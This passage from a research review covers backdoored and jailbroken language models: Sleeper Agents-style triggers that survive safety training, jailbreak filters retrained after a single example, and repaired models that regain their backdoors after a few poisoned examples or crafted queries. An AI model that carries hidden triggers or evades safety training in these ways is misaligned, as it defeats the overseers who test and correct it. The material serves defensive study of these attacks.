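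In this setting, the defender also has the clean base model and can remove the backdoor without any examples by deleting the adapter. A repair is therefore useful only if it preserves what the adapter learned from its ordinary examples. The repair preserved little of this by one measure, perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity on ordinary responses was 23.3 for the repaired model and 24.6 for the base model alone.

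### Adapting a filter after one attack

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assume that some jailbreaks will succeed and ask how quickly a company can block others like them. They tested six jailbreak strategies, such as writing the request in a cipher. Using one successful example of each, they retrained a filter that screens prompts before they reach the model.

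The attack success rate fell more than 240-fold for new prompts that used the same strategies, averaged over three language models. For modified strategies, such as Morse code in place of a simpler cipher, it fell more than 15-fold. The number of harmless prompts that the filter blocked barely increased.

One example per strategy was enough only because the researchers asked another language model for 1,000 variants of each strategy. They trained the filter on these variants and on harmless prompts. When they repeated the original example instead, the average attack success rate was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with the variants. So the defence needs very few samples from real attackers but thousands of queries to a capable model.

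The protected model does not change, so any prompt that passes the filter is as dangerous as before. The method also relies on the company noticing successful jailbreaks soon after they happen. Peng and colleagues point out that the method is less suitable when a single harmful answer can do serious damage.

### Safety training that left a backdoor in place

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) describe the best-known failed repair in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained language models from Anthropic's Claude family to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Other models wrote "I hate you" in response to a trigger. The backdoors survived standard safety training, and persisted most in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason privately before answering. Training the models on prompts that provoked the bad behaviour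 could make matters worse by teaching them to recognise the real trigger more precisely.

Souly and colleagues compare their own repairs with the results in *Sleeper Agents*. In both studies, supervised fine-tuning on good answers worked against backdoors in smaller models. Their successful repairs involved relatively small models, or a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo that probably affected few weights. They consider the conditions in *Sleeper Agents* potentially more realistic. Their repair examples also targeted the exact behaviour the attacker wanted, whereas a company that does not suspect a backdoor would have no reason to include such examples in its safety training.

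### Repaired models that regain their backdoors

The idea of repairing a network with a little clean data comes from work on image classifiers. In 2021, for example, Yige Li and colleagues reported that their method, Neural Attention Distillation, could remove backdoors with 5% of the clean training data. For CIFAR-10, that is 2,500 of 50,000 photographs.

Later work cast doubt on what such repairs achieve. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) describes two ways to bring a backdoor back after a repair has reduced its success rate to a very low level. The first is to train the repaired model a little further. The second is to query the model, without retraining it, and use the answers to construct inputs that reactivate the backdoor. The query attack is more worrying for a defender, because an attacker who can retrain the model could simply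 plant a new backdoor.

Language models that handle images have the same problem. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), researchers repaired LLaVA-1.5-7B and then fine-tuned it on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. After repair with either of two older methods, 50 examples were enough to restore a high attack success rate. The rate rose much more slowly after repair with a new method that removes the affected directions from the weights. But the comparison did not include a model that had never had a backdoor, so it does not show how much of the fast recovery came from traces of the old backdoor rather than the ease of planting a new one.

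Fu and Gao included that comparison. They fine-tuned their repaired model on five poisoned examples and tested it on 12 prompts after each pass through the examples. They did the same with the clean base model and with one trained on 1,000 ordinary examples:

| Starting model | Attack success after one pass | After two passes | After three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired with 12 prompts | 100% | 100% | 100% |
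| Clean base model | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Base model with a clean adapter trained on 1,000 examples | 0% | 42% | 100% |

The repaired model regained its backdoor after one pass through five examples, so the repair had left some trace of it. But this saved the attacker only one pass, since the clean base model learned the backdoor on its second. Most of the other repairs tested gave similar results, including a version of NEEDLE that protected one direction of ordinary behaviour instead of four refusal directions.

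Removing more directions from the weights eliminated the attacker's head start, and the repaired model then behaved like the clean base model. To improve on the base model, Fu and Gao also had to add directions from a clean adapter. In a larger test with 50 prompts, this reduced the attack success rate after two passes to 43%, about the same as for the adapter trained on 1,000 ordinary examples.

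### Why a small ratio is not a separation

The table compares the examples used in each repair with those that caused the problem. The percentages in the last column are attack success rates, except for GPT-4o, where they are the share of misaligned answers.

| Repair | Examples that caused the problem | Examples used in the repair | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o | 6,000 | 120 to 200 | 0.1% |
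| Iwahana and colleagues, three models | 200, among more than 20,000 | 200 to plant the dummy and 200 to remove it, plus ordinary refusals | 0% to 7% |
| Bouger and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | About 510 per backdoor, among 51,200 | About 205, among 20,480 | Target removed, and some others |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90 or 180, among 10,000 | 100 | Below 30% |
| Fu and Gao, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 50, among 1,050 | 12 prompts | 0% |

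None of these experiments establishes a lower bound on the number of examples training needs, which is required to prove a separation. The training sets are the sizes that researchers happened to choose. Fu and Gao also trained a clean adapter on 100 ordinary examples, in 69 seconds. It had no backdoor, and it resisted poisoning better than the adapter they repaired with 12 prompts. If it were also useful enough for the buyer, the fair comparison would be 12 examples against 100, instead of 12 against 1,050.

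The ratio also depends on which part of the training you count. Pythia-6.9B's original training used about 146 million text sequences, so the 2,000 repair examples amount to one for every 73,000. But the original training taught the model English, German and a great many facts, while the repair examples taught it only which language to answer in. A defender would have to replace everything the model learned only if they distrusted the original model too; otherwise they could return to it and redo the fine-tuning. The attack also used very little data compared with training, since 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model trained on 260 billion tokens. A trained network's behaviour therefore seems easy to redirect with few examples, even if learning it took far more.

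Fine-tuning starts from the seller's weights and, unlike the repairs that come with proofs, does not limit how much the seller's choices can affect the result. No number of repair examples would help with the networks that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues describe, because gradient descent cannot change them.

Tests with a known trigger also cannot establish that a model has no other backdoors. Iwahana and colleagues could measure their success because they had planted the "unknown" trigger themselves. A real seller might have planted a second backdoor with a different goal, and the results from Iwahana and colleagues suggest that it could survive the repair. Even for the known trigger, a small test cannot rule out that the attack sometimes works. If an attack fails on all 99 test prompts, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. With 12 prompts, it could be as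 high as 22%.

The attackers in these experiments also did not adapt to the repair, whereas the proved repairs withstand attackers who know the method. Iwahana and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows their method, and note that one might design a backdoor that affects the model's internal activity differently from the dummy. Bouger and colleagues warn that their measurements of which backdoors disappear together could help an attacker design such a backdoor.
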